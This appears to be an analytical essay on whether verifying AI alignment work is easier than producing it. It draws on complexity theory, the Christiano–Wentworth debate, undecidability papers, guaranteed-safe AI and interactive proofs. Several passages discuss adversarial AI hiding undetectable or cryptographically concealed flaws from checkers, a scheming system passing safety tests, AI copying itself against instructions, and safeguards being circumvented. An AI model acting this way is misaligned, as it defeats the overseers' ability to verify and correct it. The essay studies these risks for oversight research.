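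Wentworth answered that the main trouble was adversarial inputs, not borderline cases. A checker has to work on every input it might receive, and an adversary will look for ones that fool it. Sending back whatever seems doubtful helps little, because the adversary is looking for inputs that don't seem doubtful. Wentworth also thought the everyday examples were a biased sample, because people tend to outsource the jobs they can check. Reviewing a paper is easier than writing one only because reviewers needn't catch every problem, and almost nobody would feel competent to review if missing one carried a death sentence.

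Christiano replied that nobody would feel competent to write papers on those terms either, and that people need only a meaningful chance of catching fraud to delegate work. He agreed that it is much harder to verify that arbitrary software is secure than to write secure software. He attributed almost all of this difference to the fact that an attacker can hide one flaw anywhere, so the defender has to search everywhere. But AI systems can help search, and once one of them has correctly identified a flaw, a person can usually confirm it without much trouble, as Leike also argues about bugs. Christiano asked for an example of a vulnerability that people would struggle to confirm even after someone had pointed it out.

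Even if many flaws were hard to confirm after being pointed out, Wentworth would not expect to notice examples. Recognizing an example requires confirming the flaw, which is hard, so the lack of known examples is very weak evidence that they are rare. Wentworth offered juries as indirect evidence that such flaws exist. If juries are as unreliable as their reputation suggests, there must be trials in which one lawyer correctly points out a hole in the other's case and an ordinary person can't tell that the lawyer is right. Another commenter was unconvinced, since jurors may have misunderstood their instructions or decided to ignore them.

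In his last reply, Christiano turned this into something people could measure. Researchers can look for flaws that take one, ten or a hundred hours to confirm and see how common they are, without having to find one that is impossible to confirm. In software, they can also test whether a claimed vulnerability is real by attacking the system. Christiano had looked at some entries from the Underhanded C contest, in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and thought laypeople could quickly recognise the tricks once someone had pointed them out.

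Christiano's argument about confirming flaws is stronger than Wentworth's, at least for software. But someone has to find a flaw before anyone can confirm it, and Wentworth's worry about unnoticed failures still applies to that step. Researchers can partly address this by planting flaws and counting how many the reviewers miss, though planted flaws may be easier to find than the ones a more capable system would hide. After Christiano had left the discussion, a reader raised the related question of when people who repeatedly fix the problems an AI points out would have reason to believe that none are left.

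### Problems and proof systems

A more technical reply in the same thread defends P ≠ NP itself. P and NP are classes of problems, and one problem can have many proof systems, which are ways of writing and checking certificates. In a badly chosen system, checking may well take longer than finding. But if an algorithm finds a certificate whenever one exists and otherwise reports that there is none, a checker can ignore the certificate it is given and run that algorithm, just as it can for any problem in P. Checking a given problem therefore never has to take longer than finding if the proof system can be chosen freely. If P ≠ NP, the best check for some problems is much faster than finding a certificate.

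The reply is correct, and it is compatible with the halting example because no such algorithm A exists for halting. But it does little to help someone supervising an AI, because the checker has to be able to run A and know that A works. If the only thing that can find solutions to alignment is an AI system that people don't trust, running it a second time does not check its first answer.

### "There is a flaw" and "there is no flaw"

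Christiano and Wentworth were partly discussing different claims. Let F(D, s) mean that a design D fails in situation s. Suppose for now that people can evaluate F quickly, although critics of the analogy also dispute this. The symbol ∃ means "there exists" and ∀ means "for all".

| Claim | Form | What would establish it |
|---|---|---|
| Design D has a flaw | $\exists s\; F(D,s)$ | One situation in which D fails |
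| Design D has no flaw | $\forall s\; \lnot F(D,s)$ | An argument that covers every situation |
| Some design has no flaw | $\exists D\; \forall s\; \lnot F(D,s)$ | A design, with an argument that covers every situation |

The claim that D has a flaw resembles a problem in NP, with the failing situation as the certificate. Christiano's point about vulnerabilities concerns claims of this kind. The claim that D has no flaw resembles a problem in co-NP. To solve alignment, researchers need to establish the claim in the last row. An AI system that hands over a design settles the "there exists" part of that claim, but the checker must still prove the "for all" part, that the design has no flaw. A satisfying assignment for a 3-SAT formula is a poor model for an alignment proposal because it leaves nothing further to prove.

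Leike cites the conjecture that P ≠ NP as a reason for hope, but it also counts against optimism. It implies that no fast algorithm can determine for every design whether it is free of flaws, which is the claim people most want to check, whereas such an algorithm would exist if P equalled NP. Even if P ≠ NP, every flawless design might have a short certificate showing that it has no flaws, but only if NP equals co-NP, which most complexity theorists doubt.

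Random tests can support a "for all" claim, but they can easily miss a rare failure. If 100 yes-or-no facts describe a situation, there are about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$ possible situations. A million random tests without a failure are good evidence that D fails in fewer than about three situations per million. But if an adversary has built D to fail in exactly one situation, the chance that those tests include it is about one in $10^{24}$. An adversary can also use cryptography to hide a flaw so that finding it is as hard as breaking a code, although anyone who knows the secret can demonstrate the flaw.

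One commenter on Wentworth's post gave the example of a plan that might contain a hidden, world-ending message. People who are shown the plan can't easily verify that it has no such message, even when it has none. The commenter thought judging whether a series of actions is the first half of a strategy for taking over the world might be closer to PSPACE. That seems right, since the answer depends on how everyone else could respond, as in a game.

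Still, people often establish "for all" claims. A mathematician can prove in one page a statement about infinitely many numbers, and a program with no means of deleting files will delete none, whatever its input. The evidence has to be an argument rather than an example. Alternatively, a weak checker can test some of these claims through an interactive proof, by asking the prover questions.

When programs can run indefinitely, the difference between the two kinds of claim becomes absolute. In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) imagines a gatekeeper who decides whether programs written by an AI may run. If the rule is that a program must never open a safe, watching the program will eventually expose any violation, but no system of machine-checkable evidence covers every program that obeys the rule and none that break it. A rule that every customer must eventually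 get an answer is even harder to check, because it has the form "for every customer, there is a time". In general, nobody can confirm that a program keeps this rule, since the next customer may wait forever, or that it breaks the rule, since a customer who is still waiting may get an answer at the next step. Pérez-Acle therefore recommends requirements that a program can be seen to meet, such as publishing a signed statement before doing anything else.

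### What it costs to reject unclear proposals

A checker is sound if it accepts no false claims, and complete if it accepts all true ones. Christiano's policy of sending back whatever is unclear is meant to achieve soundness by giving up completeness.

In *Program Analysis is Harder than Verification*, Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato study checkers that answer "true" or "don't know" when given a claim about what a program does. They prove a version of Rice's theorem in which such a checker can be both sound and complete only if every claim it handles holds for all programs or for none. For any other set of claims, a sound checker must sometimes answer "don't know" when the claim is true.

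The same paper contains a result that supports Leike's view. An analyser has to produce a true claim about a program, for example that its output always lies between 1 and 5, whereas a verifier only has to check a claim that someone else supplies. Anyone with an analyser can turn it into an equally powerful verifier by checking whether the analyser's claim implies the supplied claim. When there are infinitely many possible claims, no general method turns verifiers into equally powerful analysers. In this precise sense, checking is easier than finding, even where no algorithm is right about everything.

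Engineers already use incomplete checkers. Before an operating system runs an extension to its core, the eBPF verifier tries to prove that the extension is safe, and it rejects any extension it can't prove safe, including some that are. A commenter on Wentworth's post gave the more familiar example of the many websites that don't let users enter HTML, because it is hard to tell whether a given piece of HTML is harmless, and offer a simpler formatting language such as Markdown instead.

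How many acceptable programs a checker rejects depends on the property and the method. Pérez-Acle ran 483,641 very short programs and found that sound methods could certify 98.2 per cent of them for safety. For confidentiality, which means that a program's public output doesn't depend on a secret, they could certify 42.6 per cent of the programs whose true status was known. A cruder rule, which bans any mention of the forbidden action, accepted 71.9 per cent of the safe systems with three internal states but only 47.3 per cent of those with up to five. These are toy systems, and cleverer rules would do better, but the share of safe systems rejected grew quickly with size.

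Pérez-Acle also shows how to construct, for any sound set of rules, a safe program that the rules can't certify. The program searches for a certificate of its own safety under those rules and opens the safe if it finds one. Sound rules allow no such certificate, so the search never succeeds and the safe stays shut. In tests on four sets of rules, this program was only about 940 characters longer than the rules.

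Nobody needs that particular program. Rejecting every unclear proposal works as long as the checker would accept at least one proposal that is a good solution to alignment. This is a reasonable hope for ordinary software, because programmers can choose to write code that is easy to prove correct. It is much less reasonable for large neural networks, because training doesn't select weights for being easy to reason about. A checker who insisted on a proof of good behaviour would reject every large language model that exists today, including any that are safe.

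A checker that accepts clear explanations instead of requiring proofs would accept more good work, but it might no longer be sound, because a good liar can make a false explanation look clear. Christiano very strongly expected that if a program looked obviously right but wasn't, someone could point out the mistake, and he would then see that the program's correctness had never been obvious. Wentworth expected some mistakes to get past everyone. They disagree about how sound human judgement is when someone is trying to deceive it, which neither NP nor Rice's theorem can settle.

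### Proofs that alignment is undecidable

Several papers conclude from results like these that nobody can verify alignment. In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) consider a program that runs another program, T, and then harms people. This program does harm only if T halts, so an algorithm that recognised every harmful program would also solve the halting problem. They infer that total containment of a superintelligent system is impossible in principle.

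*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, objects that Rice's theorem is about arbitrary programs, while engineers study particular ones. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is predictable, and researchers have proved much more complicated software correct, including an operating system.

Alfonseca and colleagues considered restricting the class of programs but dismissed the idea. They argue that a superintelligent system that helps with epidemics or climate change would need a general-purpose programming language and the state of the world as its input. But people can prove things about particular programs written in general-purpose languages. Their argument therefore works only if no useful superintelligent system is among the programs people can check, which may be true but doesn't follow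 from undecidability.

*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) relies on co-NP instead. It counts a system as safe only if the system does no harm on any possible input, and argues that verifying this is co-NP-complete, and so among the hardest problems in co-NP, as one would expect of a "for all" claim. This result does not imply the paper's broader conclusion that perfect safety through machine learning is logically impossible. If P ≠ NP, every fast checker fails on some systems, but a developer may still be able to build a safe system that has a short proof of safety.

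Panigrahy and Sharan's *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) depends just as heavily on strict definitions. It defines a safe system as one that never makes a false claim, and an artificial general intelligence as one that always matches or exceeds human ability. Panigrahy and Sharan prove that a safe system that people trust can't be an artificial general intelligence, because a person can easily do some task that the system can't. This is another incompleteness result, and one such task disqualifies a system that can do everything else.

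*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025), the most constructive of these papers, accepts the theorem and proposes assembling AI systems from parts with proven properties. An ordinary neural network does a fixed amount of computation on each input, so it always halts. If inputs have L bits, its developers could in principle check all $2^L$ of them. It takes less computation to pass each output through a judge function and substitute a harmless default for any it rejects, so that the system always satisfies the judge function. This guarantee can fail for AI agents, which run the network in a loop and may never produce a final output to judge. Melo and colleagues therefore add a counter that forces the agent to stop.

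A time limit makes such questions decidable, but answering them can still take a lot of computation. Pérez-Acle proves that a checker that is right about every program with a limit of T steps must spend roughly T steps on some of them, so in the worst case it saves almost no computation over running the program in isolation. The difficult case is a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicted. Programs like that don't seem to arise by chance. In a sample of 2.2 million random programs, 1.6 per cent were unsafe, and a 128-step test caught all the unsafe ones that Pérez-Acle could identify. Long tests can therefore be strong evidence about programs that nobody has designed to pass them.

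Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues against Melo and colleagues that proving one finite system safe gives a guarantee only for that system. A system that rewrites its own code becomes a different system each time, and no algorithm can determine in general whether a safety property will survive the next change. On this view, people can certify lasting safety only for systems whose behavior has stopped changing. But the theorem again covers arbitrary changes. Developers could accept only changes that come with their own proof of safety, which would preserve the guarantee but might block most of the improvements they wanted.

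The proposal from Melo and colleagues has a more immediate gap because it assumes that someone has already written the judge function. They acknowledge that defining this function is the main difficulty in practice. If the function accepts a harmful output, their system can produce that output and still satisfy every guarantee they prove.

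## The objection that alignment has no exact test of success

Melo and colleagues leave the judge function for someone else to write. It would be a predicate, an exact yes-or-no condition that a correct solution must satisfy. NP also requires a predicate, because the checking procedure V has to test for something. A deeper objection to the analogy is that alignment has no such predicate. If so, nobody has yet turned "is this AI system aligned?" into a computational problem, so it is neither computationally hard nor undecidable.

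### The refrigerator and the connector

In the comments on *My AI model delta compared to Christiano*, a reader asked Wentworth whether advanced AI would be solving problems outside NP. Wentworth replied that most real-world problems are outside NP, and gave shopping for a refrigerator as the first example.

Suppose a buyer wants the refrigerator that best fits their long-term values. To put this problem in NP, someone would have to write a Boolean circuit, a network of "and", "or" and "not" gates, that does the job of V. Some input would have to satisfy the circuit exactly when a given refrigerator was the best one. Wentworth has no idea how to write such a circuit, and thinks that even a perfect physical simulation of the buyer inside it wouldn't help. The simulation could show what the buyer says and chooses, but neither is the same as what the buyer values in the long term.

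An AI system could offer a proof that one model is best. But the proof would have to start from assumptions about the buyer's values, and Wentworth doubts that people understand their own values well enough to tell whether those assumptions are correct.

Wentworth also imagines a company in which 100 workers each make one part of a product, and the product works only if all 100 parts do. The project is too expensive to repeat. One worker builds the backup yellow connector, and the product launches and fails. Even in hindsight, the worker can't tell whether the connector was good, because finding the faulty part would be a large and expensive project of its own. If each worker independently has a 1 per cent chance of making a mistake, the product has a 37 per cent chance of working, and its failure raises the probability that the connector was faulty only from 1 per cent to about 1.6 per cent.

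The worker's problem is a lack of evidence. People may know what a good connector is, and an investigation with a big enough budget could find out whether this one was good. By contrast, more evidence about compressors and prices would not settle which refrigerator is best, because nobody has said what the evidence would need to show.

### Too much computation, or none specified

Another commenter objected to describing the refrigerator problem as outside NP. A problem can be outside NP even when it is clear exactly what to compute. For example, counting the assignments that satisfy a formula is probably outside NP, because complexity theorists believe that such a count can't be checked quickly in general. But anyone can define the count by trying every assignment and counting the ones that work. The eight-clause formula from earlier has a count of 1, and adding the ninth clause reduces it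 to 0. With 100 variables, this method would take billions of years.

Nobody can describe a computation, however long, for choosing the best refrigerator. If someone supplied a quick formula for scoring refrigerators, the problem would be in P as well as NP, because the buyer could score every model in the shop and take the best, so all the difficulty is in getting the formula.

The commenter is right, and the correction makes Wentworth's point more serious. Faster computers and better algorithms help with counting assignments, but not with a task that nobody has specified. The impossibility results about alignment also apply only to specified tasks. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites a proof that deciding whether a system has a given alignment property on every input is at least as hard as any problem in NP for simple neural networks, and undecidable for systems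 that can run arbitrary programs. Both parts of the proof assume that the property has already been stated, so they don't address the difficulty of stating it.

People can check many things without an exact test. They can recognise a bus in a photograph, for example, although few could define one exactly. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) calls tasks without clear criteria of success "fuzzy", and counts recognising objects among them. Its concern is with fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong. Nineteenth-century physicists, for instance, widely accepted that light travelled through a substance called the aether, until decisive experiments and a new theory changed their minds. So the lack of an exact test is a serious problem for alignment only if people are prone to systematic errors in judging alignment research, as physicists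 were about the aether.

### What a predicate for alignment would need

A predicate for alignment might look like this:

$$\text{Aligned}(D) \iff \text{for every } s \in S,\; A(s, D(s)).$$

Here D(s) is what the system D does in situation s, S is the range of situations that matter, and A(s, b) means that behaviour b is acceptable in situation s. The formula is easy to write because it doesn't specify which situations matter or which behaviours are acceptable.

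The rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice, which *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) discusses, shows how hard it is to define A. Whether advice does harm can depend on facts far outside the conversation. Developers could instead forbid advice that the chatbot believes to be harmful, but then they would need a reliable way to read beliefs out of a neural network. People also disagree about borderline cases of harm. Misinformation is no easier to define because a genuine photograph can mislead when shown out of context, as Andrew Dickson points out in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. Wentworth's own list of properties that are hard to check includes strategic deception and whether a system's concept of "human" or "dead" extends to new cases as ours does.

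Developers could try to learn A from examples of good and bad behaviour. One commenter in the refrigerator discussion was optimistic about this, because people find it much easier to judge an outcome than to bring it about. Another replied that people often can't tell whether their own big decisions, such as moving to another country, were good ones. Learning A is also technically difficult because, as Dalrymple and colleagues note, most kinds of data about human preferences fit many different scoring rules, however much data developers collect.

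S has to include situations that don't exist yet, some of which AI systems will create. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without help from its test driver, it probably fails less than once per million miles under the same conditions. But other drivers may become more aggressive around such cars once they are used to them. OpenAI spent months testing ChatGPT, and users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release.

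Even with A and S, people could judge only finished systems. They usually have to judge research, which requires linking results about today's systems to the behaviour of a more capable one. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute see this as a basic difference from capabilities research, where developers can train a model and measure whether it improved. Nobody can safely put a very powerful system where it could do serious harm and watch what it does, so researchers measure proxies, such as a model's honesty in tests, and have to judge what these imply.

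They also have to combine many such judgements. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence that the next AI system isn't scheming, which means covertly pursuing a hidden objective. Suppose that scheming and not scheming are equally likely at first, that a system that isn't scheming always passes a paper's test, and that a scheming one passes half the time. If the tests are independent, ten passes leave about one chance in 1,000 that the system is scheming. But suppose all ten tests depend on the same theory of how AI systems behave, there is a 10 per cent chance that the theory is wrong, and a scheming system would pass every test if the theory were wrong. The probability of scheming is then about 9 per cent, more than 90 times the estimate that assumes independence, even if every paper reports its results accurately. More tests based on the same theory would barely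 reduce it.

### Cryptography and philosophy

Other fields also lack a general test for a good answer. Leike worried that people might be unable to convince one another that an alignment proposal was correct. In the LessWrong discussions of 2022, one commenter expected the opposite problem, that convincing people would be too easy, because informal arguments with hidden flaws often persuade them, as they have in philosophy and cryptography. Making the argument formal would help only a little, since people would still need an informal argument that the formal concepts matched the ones they cared about. It is also unclear how anyone would know when to stop looking for flaws and run the system.

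Christiano replied that recognising a good cipher is clearly easier than designing one, and that the same goes for attacks and formal definitions. The commenter then asked how much work had gone into designing ciphers and how much into learning to recognise good ones. Designing the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), a widely used cipher, may have taken only a tenth of the effort that cryptographers had spent learning to recognise good ciphers by discovering the kinds of attack a cipher must withstand. Despite that effort, nobody can prove that AES is secure.

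The tenth is a guess, but the commenter is right to count the work of developing a test as part of the work of checking. Conference reviewers can judge a paper in a few hours partly because their field has spent decades working out its standards. The commenter's point doesn't rule out Leike's plan, because researchers would do most of that work once and could then use the test on thousands of AI-written proposals. But they would have to do much of the work before AI could save them any.

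Cryptographers mostly agree on what it means to break a cipher, so an attack that works ends the argument, while philosophers often disagree about whether an objection has refuted a theory. The commenter thought alignment was harder than cryptography and that philosophy was the better comparison. That seems right for arguments about what future systems will want, but too pessimistic about much of the rest of alignment. For example, if an AI system copies itself to another computer against instructions, people can see that something has gone wrong without a theory of values.

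### Which parts of alignment research have tests

The main reply is that alignment research involves more than one task. Carlsmith first distinguishes between evaluating a piece of work and evaluating the process that produced it. Someone checking whether a string theory textbook is accurate can work through its equations or find out who wrote it and how, and most people rely on some of each.

Evaluating the output means having people read the AI-written research, perhaps with help from other AI systems. Carlsmith doubts that this works at every level of difficulty. A large team of untrained workers probably couldn't judge new research in string theory, even if someone divided it into small questions. But automated alignment researchers need only match the best human experts at first, which makes their work much easier to judge than a superintelligent system's. Evaluating the process means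 examining the AI system's internal workings and testing how its behaviour carries over from tasks people can check to tasks they can't. This can justify trust in work that nobody can check directly, unless the system is scheming and behaves well only on tasks people can check.

Carlsmith distinguishes empirical from conceptual research by the kind of test available. A third category covers work that aims to improve a score.

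| Kind of research | Examples | What people can check it against |
|---|---|---|
| Improving a score | Reducing flattery, or cheating on tests | A measurement |
| Empirical research | Studying a model's internal workings; comparing methods of oversight | Predictions and new experiments |
| Conceptual research | Describing possible threats; arguing that a future system will be safe | Further argument |

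Research is conceptual in this sense if there is no test for it, however abstract or concrete the idea. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual advance, but it would count as empirical here because people could test its predictions. Research can also move from one category to another. As AI models have become more capable, researchers have been able to test ideas about deception that used to be purely theoretical.

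Improving a score comes closest to having a crisp verifier, a procedure that reliably and efficiently decides whether a result is correct without relying on judgement. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes AI systems that made progress on ten failures that benchmarks or automated audits can measure. These measurements reliably show that a score went up, but the score is only a proxy for how a model behaves in real use. The team also didn't test whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

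Carlsmith would automate the empirical work first and use it to make conceptual work easier to check. AI systems could run huge numbers of experiments on which forms of assistance help people judge arguments correctly. These experiments need questions with known answers, which are rare in philosophy and long-range forecasting. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using questions that experts can judge and non-experts can't, or finished research projects that the AI has never seen. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that people can build an automated researcher as good as the best human experts without relying on any major conceptual advance that they can't test.

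This is a good answer for most daily work, but it is less convincing for the decision to deploy a system. Someone has to combine the results of all the experiments into an estimate of risk, and Carlsmith accepts that this step is partly conceptual. Bowkis and colleagues add that even the empirical tasks require judgement. For example, a researcher who uses AI to provoke misconduct in a model has to decide which misconduct to look for and how to interpret what the model does. In most sciences, later work exposes bad judgements, and physicists could believe in the aether for decades without hurting anyone. In alignment, an overly optimistic assessment could lead a company to release a dangerous system before anyone finds the mistake.

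### Writing the predicate down

Some researchers propose to supply the missing test. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a family of methods called "guaranteed safe AI", which have three parts. A world model is a mathematical description of how an AI system's actions affect the world, and a safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier provides a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or at least a limit on the probability that it doesn't.

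With all three in place, the analogy with NP would work. An AI system could do the hard work of finding a design and a proof, and people could check the proof with a few hundred lines of code, without understanding the design or trusting the AI that produced it. Max Tegmark, a co-author of the paper, argues in the talk *Provably Safe AI* that artificial general intelligence should be illegal without quantitative safety bounds, just as it is illegal to sell a drug without them.

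Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications by ambition, from level 0, which is none at all, to level 7, which would encode everything that humans might want in every context. Engineers already write narrow ones, such as a rule that a robot must not collide with anything. Dalrymple and colleagues also consider it feasible to specify that a DNA synthesiser must not make certain pathogens, and to prove that it can't.

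Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, objects in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that this approach hasn't solved the problem but has "just moved it around a bit". Somebody still has to show that the world model matches the world, and small errors in the model add up. If it has a 0.1 per cent chance of being wrong at each step, a proof of safety guarantees at least a 90 per cent chance of safety over 100 steps, but only 37 per cent over 1,000. Dickson gives the example of the Perseverance rover, whose engineers used formal methods to check that its landing software was free of certain kinds of internal bugs. This proved nothing about whether the spacecraft would land safely on Mars. By one estimate, software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk of failure in Mars missions.

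A reader complained that Dickson was attacking grander claims than Dalrymple and colleagues make, since blocking a list of pathogens is far easier than proving that a piece of DNA could never hurt anyone. The complaint is fair, but a narrower specification covers less of what people mean by alignment. Dalrymple and colleagues answer the general objection by arguing that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world and on some account of what the AI should do, and that theirs makes these explicit. They also expect AI to help by proposing specifications, criticising them and finding cases where two of them conflict. This defends their approach well against its rivals, but it implies that the quick checking in the NP analogy begins only after people have done the hardest part, which is writing the specification.

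Software offers some evidence of how hard that part is. Wentworth thought that stating formally what a contractor's code should do was at least as much work as writing the code, and *AI for software engineering* (2025) rates the two as equally hard. *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) tested the AI model Claude Opus 4.8 on 500 real problems from software projects. The model solved 95 per cent of them when given a correct formal specification and 85 per cent without one. When it had to write the specification itself, the advantage disappeared, and only 56 per cent of its specifications passed an audit.

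Most of the bad specifications covered only part of what the program had to do. One of the 500 problems concerned a chart whose frame cut off some of the data. The correct specification requires every point to lie inside the frame and each side of the frame to touch a point. Without the second requirement, a program that drew a frame much too large could still be proved correct. Ma and colleagues used tests and AI auditors to look for gaps like this, but they acknowledge that nothing can guarantee that a formal specification matches what people meant.

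Dalrymple, known as davidad, started the Safeguarded AI programme at ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. It originally aimed to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper" that checks its outputs against a formal specification. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general-purpose AI had improved so fast that the programme no longer needed to pay for specialised systems to do the proving. By May 2026 the programme's new director, Nora Ammann, considered timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely and had made cybersecurity the first application. Formal methods have a good record in cybersecurity. In an earlier American programme, formally verified software held up against sustained attacks by expert testers, including on a crewed helicopter.

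Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI* that as AI takes over the proofs, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people have to audit carefully. The programme therefore also funds research on how to find out what people want, including how much risk they will accept, and how to combine the preferences of people who disagree. These questions are much closer to politics and philosophy than to complexity theory.

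### What a proof about P versus NP would change

A proof that P ≠ NP would not affect this objection, because it would not define acceptable behaviour. Wentworth put the chance that P = NP at 10 to 15 per cent, which is high by the standards of the field, but the refrigerator buyer has the same difficulty whether or not P = NP.

*Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) describes rumours of unpublished AI results and warns that solving P versus NP would endanger everything from bank transactions to nuclear secrets. Only a proof that P = NP would create that danger, and only if it supplied an algorithm fast enough to use.

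With such an algorithm, people could solve any problem whose solutions they could check quickly, building a solution one symbol at a time as in the 3-SAT example. The algorithm would also settle "for all" claims about situations of a given size, so people could search for a design with no flaw. But they would still have to supply F, the quick test for whether a design fails in a particular situation.

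If F or V were faulty, the algorithm would find solutions that exploited the fault. Suppose that one in a trillion possible proposals solves a problem, and that V accepts all of these plus one in a million of the others. If the algorithm picks at random from everything V accepts, only about one result in a million will be a real solution. The same V might be adequate for judging human researchers, who are mostly trying to solve the problem and would rarely produce something that only passes the check. Dalrymple and colleagues make a similar point about proxies for harm, which can match people's judgement in ordinary cases but diverge from it once a system optimises for them. The specification therefore has to be more accurate when the optimisation is more powerful.

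A fast algorithm would also make it easier to write V. People could label many examples of good and bad behaviour, and the algorithm could find the simplest rule that fits all the labels, since checking whether a rule fits is quick. The rule would probably do well on new cases similar to the labelled ones. But it would reproduce any consistent mistakes in the labels, and it could fail on cases unlike the labelled ones, which an unrestricted search would be likely to find. Today's AI systems create a milder version of this problem whenever they get better at searching for solutions while the tests they have to pass stay the same.

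## How interactive proofs let a weak checker verify more

Even with an exact predicate for alignment, nobody knows a general way to produce a short certificate that a design never fails. A certificate is a fixed text, and *A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (2025) compares checking one to reading a proof in a book, with nobody there to answer questions. A verifier who can ask the prover randomly chosen questions can check far more than the problems in NP.

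In an interactive proof, a prover with unlimited computing power tries to convince a polynomial-time verifier that a claim is true. Lund, Fortnow and colleagues (1992), in *Algebraic Methods for Interactive Proof Systems*, require that an honest prover convince the verifier of a true claim with probability at least 2/3 (completeness), and that no prover convince it of a false one with probability above 1/3 (soundness). Repeating the exchange and taking the majority verdict can make both error probabilities as small as desired.

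### Telling two graphs apart

A graph is a set of points, some of them joined by lines. Two graphs are isomorphic if relabelling the points of one turns it into the other, and that relabelling is a certificate that they are isomorphic. The claim that two graphs are not isomorphic is about every possible relabelling, of which there are 24 for four points and about $2.7 \times 10^{32}$ for 30. When Lund and colleagues wrote, nobody knew whether graph non-isomorphism was in NP, but it already had an interactive proof.

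A prover claims that two graphs are not isomorphic. One is a path, with lines 1–2, 2–3 and 3–4, and the other is a star, with lines 1–2, 1–3 and 1–4. The verifier secretly flips a coin to choose one of them, and gets the path. It relabels points 1, 2, 3 and 4 as 3, 1, 4 and 2, so the lines become 3–1, 1–4 and 4–2. It sends the prover these lines and asks which graph they came from. No point touches three lines, as point 1 does in the star, so the prover answers "the path". The prover can use this test to answer correctly every time.

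If the star is replaced with a graph that has lines 1–3, 1–4 and 2–4, the new graph is the same path with different labels, so the prover's claim is false. A shuffled copy of either graph is equally likely to be any of the 12 labelled paths on four points, so it contains no information about the coin. Even a prover with unlimited computing power can only guess, and is right half the time. The chance that it fools the verifier in all k rounds is $2^{-k}$, which is less than one in a million for 20 rounds.

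A path and a star are easy to tell apart by eye, but the verifier follows the same steps for graphs with thousands of points, which it may have no way to tell apart on its own. The protocol still convinces it that the graphs differ, without showing it how they differ.

### The sum-check protocol

The coin trick works for only a few problems. A more general method starts by turning a logical formula into a polynomial. "Not x" becomes 1 − x, "x and y" becomes xy, and "x or y" becomes

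$$g(x,y) = x + y - xy,$$

which is 1 when the formula is true and 0 when it is false. Adding up g over all four assignments gives 0 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, the number of assignments that satisfy the formula. A total of 0 would mean that no assignment satisfies it, which is a "for all" claim.

With two variables the verifier could do the addition itself, but with 100 it would have to add $2^{100}$ terms. The sum-check protocol lets it confirm the total while evaluating g only once. All the arithmetic below is modulo 13, so numbers wrap around from 12 to 0. These 13 numbers form a finite field, so we can divide by any of them except 0. The variables can now take any of these values, including ones such as 5 that don't stand for true or false.

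1. The prover states the total and sends a polynomial $p_1(x)$, which should equal $g(x,0) + g(x,1)$.
2. The verifier checks that $p_1(0) + p_1(1)$ equals the stated total. It then picks a random value r for x and sends it to the prover.
3. The prover sends $p_2(y)$, which should equal $g(r,y)$.
4. The verifier checks that $p_2(0) + p_2(1)$ equals $p_1(r)$, and picks a random value s for y.
5. The verifier calculates $g(r,s)$ itself and accepts if it equals $p_2(s)$.

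Suppose the verifier's random choices are r = 5 and s = 3. An honest prover says that 3 assignments satisfy "x or y", while a dishonest prover says that none do.

| | Honest prover, total 3 | Lying prover, total 0 |
|---|---|---|
| $p_1(x)$ | $x + 1$ | $1 - 2x$ |
| $p_1(0) + p_1(1)$ | 1 + 2 = 3, as stated | 1 − 1 = 0, as stated |
| $p_1(5)$ | 6 | −9, which is 4 |
| $p_2(y)$ | $5 - 4y$ | $5 - 6y$ |
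| $p_2(0) + p_2(1)$ | 5 + 1 = 6, as required | 5 − 1 = 4, as required |
| $p_2(3)$ | −7, which is 6 | −13, which is 0 |
| $g(5,3)$ | 6, so the verifier accepts | 6, so the verifier rejects |

The liar can't send x + 1 in the first step because that line's values at 0 and 1 add up to 3. It has to send a different line, and two different lines meet at most once, in this case at x = 0. If the verifier had picked 0, which had a 1-in-13 chance, the liar could have told the truth from then on and escaped. Otherwise it has to lie again in the second round, with another 1-in-13 chance of escaping. Its overall chance is at most $1 - (12/13)^2$, or about 15 per cent.

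In general, two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points. For m variables, each with degree at most d, and arithmetic modulo a prime p, this gives the soundness bound

$$\Pr[\text{the verifier accepts a false total}] \le \frac{md}{p}.$$

A larger prime makes the bound much smaller and adds only a few digits to each number. For the earlier 3-SAT formula with 100 variables and 400 clauses, a prime just above $2^{100}$ is large enough that no nonzero count can wrap round to 0. The degrees of all the variables add up to at most 1,200, so the verifier accepts a false count with probability below one in $10^{27}$. The prover sends at most 1,300 numbers of about 31 digits each.

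An interactive proof is far better than testing random situations, because an adversary can hide a flaw in just one situation. In the sum-check protocol, a prover who leaves out a single assignment has to send a polynomial that is wrong at almost every point.

### IP = PSPACE

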